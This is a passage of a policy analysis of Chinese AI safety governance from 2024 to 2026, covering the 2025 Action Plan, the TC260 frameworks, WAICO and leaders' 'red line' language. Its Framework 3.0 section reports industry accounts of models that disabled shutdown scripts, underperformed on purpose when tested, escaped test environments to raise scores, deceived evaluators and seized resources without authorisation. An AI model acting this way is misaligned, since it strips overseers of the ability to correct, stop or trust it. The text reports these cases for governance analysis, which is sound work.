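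The scientists had access to officials that week. Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao joined their colleagues in presenting the statement to officials. The two also met Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo, and Hinton talked to a vice minister of science and technology. Two signatories, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, work at CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, which had no signatories in Venice. These contacts are better documented than any the dialogues had before. The drafters had very likely finished by then, so the meetings are a poor test of whether personal contact works. They do show that a government can welcome the scientists warmly while publishing a document that omits their main proposals.

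Participants at the conference also used the words missing from the plan. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had co-hosted the scientists, published a risk management framework with Concordia AI that sets red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers such as self-replication and deception. An accompanying report tested 18 large models against them. Zheng Nanning, who had lectured the Politburo in April, warned from the main stage that AI that controlled its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". A general ban on such language therefore can't explain its absence from the plan.

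### AI, or AI safety, as a public good

The plan's English text calls AI "an international public good that benefits humanity". IDAIS's Venice statement, the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, uses similar language about AI safety rather than AI itself, so the two sides are asking for different things.

Economists call something a public good if nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. Preventing an AI catastrophe fits this definition. If a laboratory in California stops its model from escaping, people in Chengdu are safer too, whether or not they paid for the work. Each country is tempted to let others pay, so the scientists wanted governments to coordinate and fund safety together.

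AI mostly doesn't fit the definition of a public good, because a company can charge for its model and a government can stop the sale of chips. An openly released model comes closer, since anyone can copy it. But "AI is a public good" works well as a demand that those who have the technology share it. The Chinese text is more careful than the English, saying that AI "can also be" (也可以是) an international public good.

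The two ideas can conflict. Once a developer releases a model openly, people can keep copies anywhere, so no authority can carry out the "immediate termination" that the Ditchley signatories wanted for systems that cross a red line. Someone who cares most about access will want more open releases, which someone who cares most about control may want to limit.

### The case for signalling

The signalling explanation is that Chinese officials want to help make the rules and to be seen as a responsible and generous power, whether or not they are also worried about AI. The argument for it is based on the plan's audience, its contents and what the government did around the time of its release.

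Rules written by other countries can be expensive for Chinese companies. If a group of rich countries agreed on a safety test for medical chatbots, and Indonesia admitted only chatbots that passed it, a Chinese company would have to satisfy a foreign laboratory before it could sell to a hospital in Jakarta. China can avoid this by helping to write the test or by getting Indonesia to recognise Chinese tests. The Action Plan pursues both, through a larger role for the international standards bodies to which China belongs and through the platforms for mutual recognition.

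Chinese officials also fear losing access to the technology. At a ministerial meeting during the conference, the science minister, Yin Hejun, named technological monopolies and the gap between rich and poor countries as major challenges. The Star's *China warns of AI 'monopoly' as US effort quickens* (2025) links the products on show in Shanghai to Chinese developers' efforts to set world standards and gain global market share, and to Beijing's push for self-reliance in critical technologies. China is short of advanced chips, so it would benefit if the world came to see withholding technology as unfair.

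Developing countries are natural allies for the Action Plan, which promises them help with infrastructure, joint laboratories, training and data, and calls on the leading AI countries to provide it. China hosted more than thirty countries and international organisations at the ministerial meeting. Concordia AI judged that the discussion centred on cooperation within the Global South, and noted that the official summary put little emphasis on risk and safety.

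The plan names the United Nations as the "main channel" for governing digital technology and supports two new UN bodies on AI, a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments. Every state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, so developing countries hold a majority and China cannot be left out, whereas it has no seat in the Global Partnership on AI. Four days after the conference published the plan, China's ambassador to the UN sent it to the Secretary-General. In his letter, cited here in its Spanish version (Fu Cong, 2025, *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General*), he presents the plan as a follow-up to the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology, and asks the Secretary-General to circulate it as a General Assembly document. This request is very clear evidence that the plan was intended for UN member states.

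Chinese officials could not have written and translated the plan's thirteen points in the two or three days after the United States published its own AI action plan, though they may have revised a sentence or two in response. They released the plan at the Shanghai conference, which meets every July, so the timing is weaker evidence of a response than it seems. The contrast between the plans was still good for Beijing. CADE's *China unveils Global AI Governance Action Plan two days after US strategy* (2025) describes an American strategy that promotes American models and a Chinese one that stresses cooperation between states and fairness in development.

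At the opening ceremony, Li Qiang also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, tentatively based in Shanghai. Its stated aims were to deepen cooperation on innovation, spread the benefits of AI and coordinate governance. The vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, invited other countries to help design it. Founding the organisation would address China's fear of being excluded from institutions run by others.

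CnAISDA also engaged internationally. It ran a three-hour session on development and safety, the conference's first plenary on the subject, with Hinton, Bengio and Yao among the speakers. Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, said there that CnAISDA's founders had acted "with the support of the government". Singer and colleagues had guessed that the commission was CnAISDA's sponsor, and Huo's appearance makes this more likely.

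The session's main product was a new version of the safety commitments that Chinese companies had made the previous December. The companies now promised to take part in "global dialogues on AI safety, security, and governance" and to assess the abuse of AI in high-risk settings. The new text no longer mentions AI agents or robots, and it does not define the "frontier" risks it tells companies to prevent.

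Such documents also have some domestic use. Samm Sacks, a researcher at New America who attended the conference in 2026, wrote for DigiChina that officials use careful language on stage, which companies interpret and may benefit from following. A Chinese company could read the 2025 plan as encouragement to release open models and sell abroad, but would learn much less about what regulators might forbid.

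### Why leave out the strongest words?

The plan contains neither red lines nor a warning about loss of control. If it was written for foreign readers, including both would have been an obvious way to reassure them. The Bletchley Declaration had not committed China to anything, and these words need not have either. There are several possible reasons for the omission, and more than one may apply.

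The most likely explanation is that the drafters wanted to convey something else. Governments in Africa or Southeast Asia without large AI laboratories worry about being left behind. To them, a red line may sound like an excuse for countries that already have the technology to keep it from the rest. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, made a related point about China's language at the 2026 conference, saying that policymakers in Washington are primed to dismiss it but are not its target audience. China also had little to gain in Washington in July 2025, when the US government's own plan was about promoting American AI.

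Open source gave the drafters another reason to play down the risk that AI might escape human control. Chinese companies release many of their best models openly, and the plan devotes a point to encouraging this. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, wrote for DigiChina in 2026 that the popularity of these models gives China a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology. Warnings about losing control of AI would not help to promote open release.

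Concern about verification may also help explain why the plan omitted red lines. The Shanghai Consensus demanded red lines that others can verify, so if the Chinese government endorsed them, it would soon face requests to inspect Chinese models. In Paris, CnAISDA had already dropped the scientists' ideas on verification. But the plan could have mentioned red lines without verification, so this concern alone doesn't explain the omission.

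The last plausible possibility is that the drafters of the plan passed over the Framework's sentence about AI seizing control from people because of where it appears. It is in the chapter that lists risks, and the drafters copied from the chapters on principles and measures. The plan also doesn't mention weapons or cyberattacks, which are in the same list. This would explain why "loss of control" is missing, but not "early warning", which is a measure. Xi had asked for early warning in April, and the drafters evidently knew his remarks, because they used his phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges". Why the plan leaves it out remains unclear.

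In 2024 and 2025, TC260 wrote about machines seizing control in a technical guide for Chinese companies, while the diplomatic plan left the subject out. If Chinese officials used the language of runaway AI mainly to impress foreigners, it should have been more prominent in the plan than in the guide.

CnAISDA's initiative in Paris is the exception, since its English version offered foreign delegates thresholds for AI that might endanger humanity. But that was at a summit in a Western capital, and the speakers were scientists. Beijing may use Yao and Xue Lan to address audiences worried about catastrophe, and diplomats to address those that want data centres.

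### The conference in 2026

A year later the conference document was noticeably stronger on safety. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) calls for "technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response systems", wording that was missing in 2025, and for AI to always remain under human control. It asks the world's leading AI companies to develop new models prudently and fit them with guardrails. It also calls for clear limits on what AI agents may decide and arrangements for managing crises on a global scale.

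Most of this came from the top leadership. Xi attended the conference for the first time. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the American research institute MIRI, quotes him as asking in his speech for "measures to forestall loss of control" and then for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, to prevent abuse and keep AI under human control. The Chair's Statement follows the second request almost item by item. It does not repeat "loss of control" and contains no red lines, so the conference document was again milder than some of what people said at the conference.

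The new paragraphs also resemble the statement that the IDAIS scientists had signed in London three months earlier, as both deal with attacks on critical infrastructure and with terrorists and criminals who misuse AI. However, according to DigiChina, China and the United States were already trading cybersecurity measures over advanced models before the conference, so officials had their own reasons to raise the subject. The organisers did not adopt the scientists' distinctive request for thresholds that trigger testing and delay a release.

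Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group gave DigiChina a reason for the change that fits the signalling explanation. In Lu's account, officials treated the dangers of the most advanced systems as distant while Chinese models lagged behind. Now that Chinese models are close to the best American ones, China has more to gain from showing foreign customers and governments that it shares their concerns. Lu left open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic. More powerful models would also give China more reason for real worry, and the two motives are hard to distinguish using speeches alone.

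### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Beijing has put more diplomatic effort into the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) than into any other part of the 2025 programme, which suggests that it is a priority. Representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to found WAICO on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among them. The next day, Xi presented the organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative.

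WAICO, however, is an independent organisation outside the UN, which the plan had called the main channel. Under the Chair's Statement, WAICO is to uphold the UN Charter and maintain contact with other international bodies. Schaefer sees it as a bid to compete with the United States over AI governance and a counterweight to Western-led groups such as the Global Partnership on AI. She thinks it is more attractive than China's earlier attempts at technology organisations, most of which achieved little, but she wants to see a broader range of members before she believes it is working.

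The "AI safety governance alliance" that TC260 proposed to study in Framework 1.0 may have been an early version of WAICO. WAICO is also meant for developing countries, but its name does not include "safety". Its founding agreement does include the aim that AI should be "beneficial, safe and fair". In the Chair's Statement, though, its purpose is to narrow the AI gap between rich and poor countries by building capacity for innovation, application and governance. The scientists in Shanghai had also wanted an international body, but they wanted it to coordinate red lines and verify that developers keep to them. WAICO's published aims do not include this work.

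More countries joined at the end of July 2026. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. Beijing Daily reported that the standing committee of China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that China was the first country to ratify it and that the organisation had 38 founding members. According to Xinhua, Guo said China was still working to get it running, and that the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South.

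## Framework 2.0 of September 2025 and the standards built on it

The Action Plan of July 2025 left out loss of control. Seven weeks later, on 15 September, TC260 published Framework 2.0, which made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. The scientists in the dialogues had been asking governments for that kind of attention for two years. But people who work for the CAC or alongside it wrote Framework 2.0. They publish every September, and they took much of its wording from earlier Chinese documents.

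### What changed from version 1.0

Framework 1.0 listed runaway AI last among its 26 risks. TC260 kept the risk in version 2.0 and added a principle on "trustworthy application and preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控). In *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory calls version 2.0 a "major leap" because its main aim is now to keep AI under human control.

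Tsinghua CISS reprints the entry on the risk itself, headed "Emergence of AI self-awareness and loss of human control", in its glossary of AI terms. TC260 warns that AI "may undergo sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence", after which it could "autonomously acquire external resources, replicate itself, and develop self-awareness". It might then seek power and compete "with humanity for control". In the Chinese text, TC260 is more guarded and only "does not rule out" (不排除) such a leap.

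Everything except the leap was already in version 1.0. The leap resembles the "intelligence explosion" that Gao Wen had warned of in 2021, but TC260 did not say that AI would cause it by improving itself. The heading also refers to AI "breaking away from human control" (脱离人类控制), almost the same wording that the Ditchley signatories used in Chinese in 2023, but this is an ordinary way to express the idea in Chinese, so the match is weak evidence of influence.

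The countermeasures changed more than the description of the risk did. According to Sheehan and Singer, loss of control is listed first in a new appendix of "Fundamental Principles for Trustworthy AI". TC260 calls for a "human control system" at critical stages, so that people keep the final say, and suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for "extreme situations". A circuit breaker stops a system when something goes wrong, and one-click control lets an operator immediately take over. Neither helps much if the system has already copied itself to a server that the operator can't reach.

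TC260 also wants developers to test regularly whether a model might pose a risk of loss of control. Version 1.0 recommended regular safety tests but none for this risk, so the new test is the closest Framework 2.0 comes to the scientists' proposals. According to the English version of the glossary, developers "will be required" to run the test. According to the Chinese version, they run it regularly, with no mention of a requirement. The Framework is not binding in either language, and the passage sets no capability level at which a developer would have to stop.

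TC260 explains more fully than before how AI could add to the danger from weapons. Developers train models on broad collections of text, which include the basic science behind nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. They may then connect the models to tools that look up further documents, and terrorists could exploit the combination. Sheehan and Singer think this may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that modern training inevitably takes in such knowledge. TC260 still recommends keeping sensitive data out of the training set, which is hard to reconcile with its explanation that broad training text includes the basic science.

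Framework 2.0 also uses "loss of control" (*shikong*) for the danger that governments can no longer control who knows how to make a weapon (知识、能力失控). In that case the AI may be doing exactly what its user asks, so these uses of *shikong* shouldn't be counted as signs of the scientists' influence.

Framework 2.0 was the first Chinese document of its standing to discuss open models, which anyone can download and modify. TC260 warned that a flaw in a popular open model would spread to every product built on it, and that criminals would find it easier to train "malicious models". Sheehan and Singer point out that the only countermeasure is a call for better assessment of how flaws spread. The framework also adds a category of risks for AI's effects on society, including falling demand for labour, emotional dependence on chatbots, and the electricity, land and water that data centres consume.

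Finally, TC260 set out how to grade risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five levels, from low to extremely serious, and three criteria: the setting in which people use a system, its level of intelligence, and the scale of use. Version 1.0 had introduced only the general idea of grading.

These grades differ from the thresholds the scientists proposed in Venice. Suppose a laboratory has trained a model that can copy itself to other computers, but has not released it. Under the Venice proposal, the laboratory would have to measure that ability and make a safety case if it exceeded a certain level. Under TC260's criteria, the model would rate high for intelligence, but it has no application and no users, so its grade would depend on how much weight the assessor gave to intelligence.

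### "Red line" and "early warning"

Neither the loss-of-control entry nor the new principle contains "red line" (*hongxian*) or "early warning" (*yujing*). A drafter working from an IDAIS statement would have had most reason to use those terms in these two passages. The principle is one sentence long, and most of it predates the dialogues.

| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Earlier use | The same principle in Framework 3.0, September 2026 |
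|---|---|---|
| Basic norms covering technical protection, "value alignment" (价值对齐) and joint governance | "Value alignment" is a term from AI research | Omitted |
| "Safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控) | The 2017 plan; Xi at the Politburo in 2018 | Omitted |
| Strictly guard against loss of control that threatens human survival and development | TC260's own warning of 2024 did not mention human survival | Prevent "behavioural loss of control" by AI agents and other prominent risks |
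| "Always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下) | The ethical norms of 2021; Xi's Initiative of 2023 | Kept |
| No early warning | | "Risk early warning" (风险预警) |

The clause about human survival is the one most likely to have come from the scientists, whose statements up to Venice all mentioned existential risk. In the explainer that Sheehan and Singer quote, Hong Yanqing wrote that Framework 2.0 had brought "existential risks" into policy considerations. But the clause contains no test, threshold or forbidden behaviour that would connect it to a particular statement, and by 2025 the idea was familiar from the Chinese press.

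Early warning appeared a year later, and how it got there is much clearer. In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the principle calls for a system of laws and regulations, technical monitoring, risk early warning and emergency response, to prevent abuse and keep AI under human control. Xi had asked for the same things in the same order at the World AI Conference two months before. The principles refer to "safety bottom lines" (安全底线) and not to red lines, much as Xue Lan had in a Chinese magazine after signing the red lines in Beijing.

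Oddly, version 2.0 lacked the formula, although Xi had used most of it at a Politburo study session in April 2025. The drafters may have settled the text by then, or nobody may have expected a technical committee to repeat a line from such a session.

### Who writes the frameworks

The CAC guides the work, and its subordinate bodies organise it. Geopolitechs reports that TC260 led the drafting of version 1.0 and gathered comments from across the Chinese AI community. CNCERT, the national computer emergency centre, organised the work on version 2.0 with AI institutes and companies, according to the CAC's announcement. TC260 then issued the result as one of its technical documents. CNCERT's background in emergency response may help explain why version 2.0 includes circuit breakers.

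The organisers changed again in 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre among the institutions that TC260 assembled but does not mention CNCERT. The framework's basic structure stayed the same through each change of organiser, which is consistent with each group having started from the previous year's text.

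Sheehan and Singer write that the acknowledgments at the end of Framework 2.0 include the most influential technical organisations close to the government, along with leading laboratories, universities and companies, such as Alibaba and Huawei. Several institutions involved in the dialogues could fit that description. TC260's *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft guide to using AI safely that cites Framework 2.0 as its list of risks, is better evidence of who does the drafting, because it names 22 organisations and about fifty people.

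The organisations listed include the Shanghai AI Innovation Center, which is affiliated with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a co-host of the scientists in July 2025. They also include Zhongguancun Laboratory, whose experts had quoted the Venice meeting in their commentary on Framework 1.0. The list does not include the Beijing Academy of AI or Tsinghua University, although Tsinghua had helped with the February 2024 requirements. Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Fu Ying are not among the people named. The other organisations are mainly standards institutes, security testing centres, technology companies, two state banks, and the data centres of ministries such as health, education and emergency management.

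Some institutions from the dialogues take part in drafting the standards, but this is weaker evidence of the dialogues' influence than it sounds. Tsinghua and the Shanghai laboratory are large, and an engineer who comments on a standard for one of them may never have met anyone who signed an IDAIS statement.

The China Media Project, a research group sceptical of China's claims about AI safety, looked at who contributed to a set of generative AI standards released in March 2025. Two of the scientists who contributed had written a paper on international AI safety with Sheehan and Singer. Some people who discuss catastrophic risk with foreign colleagues therefore also help write Chinese standards, although these particular standards are mostly about political content.

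The CAC also turned to the Shanghai laboratory to explain Framework 2.0, publishing Wang Yingchun's commentary on its own website. According to Jiang, Wang described humanity's long-term survival as one of the things the document protects. The regulator evidently trusts researchers at an institution that hosts the dialogues. But the commentary was published after the framework, so it shows how the CAC wanted people to read the text and is little evidence of who supplied the ideas.

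### Rival agencies

Other parts of the Chinese government besides the CAC also have ambitions in AI safety. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, published its own AI safety framework in 2022, two years before TC260's. In its *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026), CAICT builds on that framework and on three of its other reports, the oldest from 2021, and promises companies a comprehensive plan of action. Chinese AI companies therefore have two series of official guidance on AI safety.

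The competition to become China's AI safety institute had shown the same tendency. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* argues that the government made CnAISDA a coalition to avoid picking a winner among institutions with overlapping claims to expertise. None of CnAISDA's eight founding members belongs to the CAC, while two are think tanks under the industry ministry. The official who publicly confirmed the government's backing came from the economic planning commission.

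This matters for the dialogue explanation because Yao, Xue and Fu, who run CnAISDA, have known official connections mainly to agencies other than the CAC, which writes the frameworks. If the CAC wanted to establish itself as the authority on AI safety, it would have little reason to borrow visibly from a network it did not control, but good reason to publish something every year and cover whatever risks its rivals were covering.

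The rivalry has limits, though. The first organisation named in TC260's draft guide is the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which is also under the industry ministry. Agencies that compete for authority may still share the few people who know how to write a technical standard, and those people can carry ideas from one agency to another.

Geopolitechs expected a division of labour to settle part of the contest, with the CAC keeping its regulatory system at home and the new World AI Cooperation Organization replacing CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance abroad. If that happens, CnAISDA, the institution closest to the scientists, will lose much of its purpose, while TC260's yearly updates will continue.

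### Why an internet regulator worries about runaway AI

The CAC's main concern is what people can read and say online. Sheehan and Singer write that China's binding AI rules are driven mainly by the aim of controlling politically sensitive content, and less by concerns about privacy, discrimination and jobs. They do not expect this to change, and they note that content risks are as firmly established in Framework 2.0 as before.

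The China Media Project uses the standards of March 2025 to argue that Western researchers have mistaken shared vocabulary for shared concerns. These standards, which took effect that November, keep the bank of 2,000 test questions and the 31 risks from TC260's requirements of February 2024. One of the bodies that drafted the standards had helped produce a set of sample questions that treat advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratisation as an example of undermining national unity.

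The group's researcher, Alex Colville, then asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and praised the government's work. Alibaba's model suggested some programmes and added official ones. One question to three models is a tiny test, but it illustrates what companies have to get right before the CAC will let them launch a product. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the safety commitments of December 2024 had also contributed to the standards, so when they promise foreigners that their models are safe, they may mean this kind of safety.

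Colville's argument about priorities is convincing, but it does not explain why TC260 would write about AI that copies itself, which has nothing to do with Uyghur culture or Taiwan. Sheehan and Singer suggest a motive that connects these concerns. An AI that escaped human control would also escape the Party's control. Chinese regulators have spent years controlling what chatbots say, so they do not need foreign scientists to warn them about this risk.

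That is the motive in the domestic explanation, and the drafting process accounts for the rest. The CAC revises the previous year's text for a deadline every September. Its drafters read foreign rules and company reports, add whatever has changed in the technology, and repeat the leaders' latest phrases. Jiang reports that the preface to version 2.0 gives progress "beyond expectation" as the reason for the update, above all in reasoning models and in small, capable open models. These had become major news in China with DeepSeek's success that January. On this account, the Framework would have contained a passage on loss of control in 2025 even if the scientists' dialogues had never taken place.

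Other official bodies were less worried. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI might escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it was unlikely soon. TC260 was therefore not bound to make loss of control a principle. Somebody in the drafting group had to argue for it, and may well have been influenced by the scientists, directly or through the press.

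### From framework to standards

Sheehan and Singer compare Framework 2.0 to the US standards agency's AI risk framework, which is also non-binding, but they expect China to turn its framework into binding standards and other regulatory tools much faster. The record so far supports their prediction about speed. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0 came out, TC260 released a draft plan for the technical standards needed to implement it. Concordia AI noted that China's plans for AI standards at that time explicitly mentioned the safety risks of the most advanced systems.

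The first standards from the plan to take effect were about labelling AI-generated content, the subject the CAC had always cared about most. The CAC made the main labelling standard mandatory (numbered "GB"). The March 2025 requirements for chatbots are formally only recommended ("GB/T"), although companies need to meet them to get a product registered.

TC260 moved even faster after Framework 2.0. On 22 September, a week after the release, it issued a guide to emergencies involving AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes the guide as a scheme for classifying, grading and responding to incidents that does not explicitly address frontier risks. Three days later, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer found the scheme behind the standard rather bureaucratic, but the committee wants each industry's regulators to adapt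 it to their field.

TC260's draft guide of January 2026 turns the warning about loss of control into instructions for ordinary users of AI. A hospital that wanted a system to read X-rays, for example, would first list the risks with the help of Framework 2.0 and assign the system one of the five grades. Every supplier would need a safety rating at least as high as that grade. The hospital would name a person with primary responsibility and draw up a plan for "monitoring and early warning" (监测预警) and emergency response. To keep people in final control, it would also arrange for one-click takeover, a return to an earlier version and an emergency shutdown. It would then test the system and retest it every year.

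The tests cover everyday failures. A system that generates text must not produce illegal or false content. One that moves a machine must avoid collisions, violent shaking and repeated freezing. One that helps with major decisions must be explainable and free of hidden backdoors. The hospital could complete every step without anyone checking whether the model deceives its testers or can copy itself.

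This guide treats loss of control (*shikong*) as a narrower, practical matter. The term appears in an instruction to give machines that work near people a switch that staff can easily reach, in case the machines go out of control and nobody can stop them. "Early warning" means roughly what it meant in the State Council's 2017 plan, that somebody should watch for trouble. The names of the top four risk grades (一般, 较大, 重大 and 特别重大) are the ones Chinese law uses for natural disasters and industrial accidents. For ethical risks, the drafters refer readers to TC260's January 2021 guideline.

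An off switch is still sensible for the guide's readers, which are hospitals, banks and schools that do not train advanced models. The scientists aimed their proposals at a handful of developers. A standard that required those developers to test for loss of control, and to stop work if the test gave a certain result, would be far better evidence that the dialogues had affected Chinese rules.

### Version 3.0

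TC260 published the third version, Framework 3.0, on 14 September 2026. Its opening chapters come closer to the scientists' red lines than anything the committee had written before. It covers the three main points on the Beijing list of 2024 that were missing from Framework 1.0: self-improvement, AI that deceives its overseers, and cyberattacks carried out by AI. Framework 1.0 had discussed only cyberattacks carried out by people.

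In the preface, TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of "recursive self-improvement" (自我递归提升) and asks whether the speed and direction of progress will go beyond what people can foresee and control. The list of risks includes models that obtain permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive their evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. It also includes AI agents that set out to do a legitimate task, break the rules and start a cyberattack on their own initiative.

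In a box in the text, TC260 bases the new material on industry reports of models that rewrote or disabled a script meant to shut them down, deliberately did worse when they noticed that they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. The two lists alone might suggest that the scientists had influenced the text, since they had presented their red lines to Chinese officials in March 2024 and devoted the Shanghai meeting of July 2025 to deception. But although the scientists had needed to argue in 2024 that such cases might happen, by 2026 a drafter could find them in the news.

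The question about foresight and control also has a Chinese precedent, in Zheng Nanning's warning at the World AI Conference in July 2025.

The two approaches still differ in form, because the scientists wanted an AI system that crossed a red line to be shut down, while TC260 describes the same behaviour as a risk to manage. Much of the new material is about agents, which have their own appendix. TC260 discusses open models again, warning that users can remove the safeguards and that nobody can repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because their makers set the safety rules without letting outsiders check them.

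Officials who explained the new version to the public stressed more familiar problems. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre named two weak points in current practice. One was the lack of regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the quality of safety filters. The other was poor coordination on data security and personal information. Neither involves AI escaping human control. A Wang Zhiwei is also listed as a drafter of the January guide, so Wang probably helps write these documents.

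In the same report, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. This is a step toward the independent audits that the Ditchley signatories asked for in 2023. Chinese regulators also inspect many other products this way.

### Chinese readers or foreign ones?

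The frameworks give some support to the signalling explanation. TC260 published an official English translation of each version. According to Geopolitechs, version 2.0 calls for work on global rules through the United Nations, APEC, the G20 and BRICS. Hong Yanqing told Chinese readers that the document matched international practice and offered the world a "China solution".

Sheehan and Singer considered this evidence and still concluded that the main audience is domestic. The frameworks have led to Chinese standards but not to any international agreement. The timing also suggests a domestic audience. The CAC launched version 2.0 at its own Cybersecurity Week, although the UN General Assembly was to meet the following week. China took a different text to New York, a rather vague initiative on spreading AI through the economy. Sheehan and Singer see the Framework's foreign role as leading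 by example. Singer organises Track II dialogues between American and Chinese experts, so he has no obvious interest in concluding that the Framework was written for a domestic audience.

Their conclusion makes the passages on loss of control more credible as a statement of what Chinese specialists think. It doesn't show where the specialists got their ideas, because a text for domestic readers can borrow from abroad as easily as a diplomatic one. Sheehan and Singer also caution that Beijing still gives development more weight than risk in what it says and does, though they think the technical detail may mean it is starting to take its own safety language seriously.

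TC260 released version 3.0 on the first day of Cybersecurity Week, as it had done with version 1.0, and would have published it that week even if Xi and President Trump had not been about to meet. Concordia AI discussed the release in the context of that meeting, and the timing could look like a signal to Washington.

Geopolitechs's doubts about academics' influence on policy are an observer's impression, and it cites no case of officials rejecting a particular idea. The doubts are also more plausible for professors who write articles and sign statements than for academics in general, since universities have helped TC260 with its drafts.

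### The Tsinghua glossary

In one case the wording clearly passed from TC260 to an institution involved in the dialogues. Tsinghua CISS, which runs the talks with Brookings, dated its glossary entry on loss of control 28 December 2025, three months after Framework 2.0. The entry's author, Li Qiang, is a specialist in military law at the China University of Political Science and Law and a member of the centre's working group on AI terms.

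Li found no Chinese definition of loss of control, so began with the dictionary meaning of "control" and distinguished two ways of losing it. A system may stop following its rules or its users' wishes, or people may lose the ability to manage it. Li then quoted TC260's passage on self-awareness and escape from human control as a "useful reference". Li's definition covers any AI system that fails to operate in line with human goals, or that people cannot effectively oversee and intervene in. This is much broader than TC260's scenario, because a chatbot that keeps recommending the wrong dose of a medicine would meet the first half of the definition without being self-aware or seeking power.

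Li also proposed applying to AI, by analogy, two tests that international lawyers use to decide when a state is responsible for an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it helps to organise and plan the group's operations, as well as paying for or equipping it. It has "effective control" only if it ordered the specific act. A company that sets an agent's goals and provides its computers, but doesn't approve each step, would presumably have overall control of the agent but not effective control of what it does.

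Li again cites Framework 2.0 for measures against loss of control, namely the principle on human control, safety filters and regular tests by developers. Li cites no IDAIS statement, although Fu Ying had signed three. A Chinese lawyer would naturally cite an official document as the authority, so this does not prove that Li thought little of the scientists' work.

The glossary also quotes a 2025 white paper on AI agents that uses the term "behavioural loss of control" (行为失控). Nine months later, the same term appeared in Framework 3.0's loss-of-control principle. TC260 may have taken it from the white paper, from the glossary or from common usage among Chinese engineers.

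In January 2026, Tsinghua CISS put the entry on its English website, where American participants in the talks can read it. If a joint text from the talks later defines loss of control in Li's words, and a Chinese ministry then uses the same definition, the dates alone will make it look as if the ministry copied the dialogue.

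## Speeches by Chinese leaders and diplomats, 2024 to 2026

A leader can take up a new idea in a speech sooner than a standards committee, which needs months to put one into an official document. On 16 January 2024, Premier Li Qiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI development needed a red line. The scientists at Ditchley had published their call for red lines eleven weeks earlier. They met in Beijing and said what the lines should be almost eight weeks after Li's speech.

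Speeches like Li's contain some of the strongest official language on AI risk, but they are the hardest texts to trace to their sources. State media often publish only a summary, interpreters choose the English words that foreigners quote, and nobody lists the drafters. When a source can be identified, it is usually earlier Chinese official language.

### A red line at Davos

Li made the remark while answering a question. His prepared address, *在世界经济论坛2024年年会开幕式上的特别致辞* (2024), is about trade and economic trust. It mentions AI once, in a list of technologies that Chinese companies are adopting quickly. Its main point about technology is that no country should use it to contain another.

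Afterwards, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #9*, Li replied at length to a question about China's role in governing AI. In the English version quoted in AFP's *China premier says 'red line' needed in AI development* (2024), Li said AI should develop in a way "conducive to the progress of humanity", so there should be "a red line that must not be crossed". Caixin Global (2024) also reports him saying that people must control machines, not the other way round. The forum's collection of quotations, Whiting's *From Sam Altman to António Guterres* (2024), quotes Li calling AI a "double-edged sword" with risks to security and ethics.

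Concordia AI later summarized this as Li saying that human control over AI is a red line. That is a fair reading, but it is more precise than the remark itself. In AFP's version, the red line follows from the point about human progress, and Li did not say what would cross it. He also announced no new policy. His examples of Chinese work on the subject were the World AI Conference and two expert committees in Shanghai, the city he had run until 2022.

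### What Chinese officials call a red line

Chinese officials use "red line" for both measurable limits and political warnings. One such limit requires the country to keep at least 1.8 billion *mu* of farmland, about 120 million hectares. The warnings include Xi Jinping's statement to President Biden in November 2022 that Taiwan was the first red line in relations between their countries. Two years later, at the meeting where they agreed on human control of nuclear weapons, Xi gave Biden four red lines: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political system, and its right to development. There is no possible test for whether someone has crossed the last of these, and Beijing decides for itself when that has happened.

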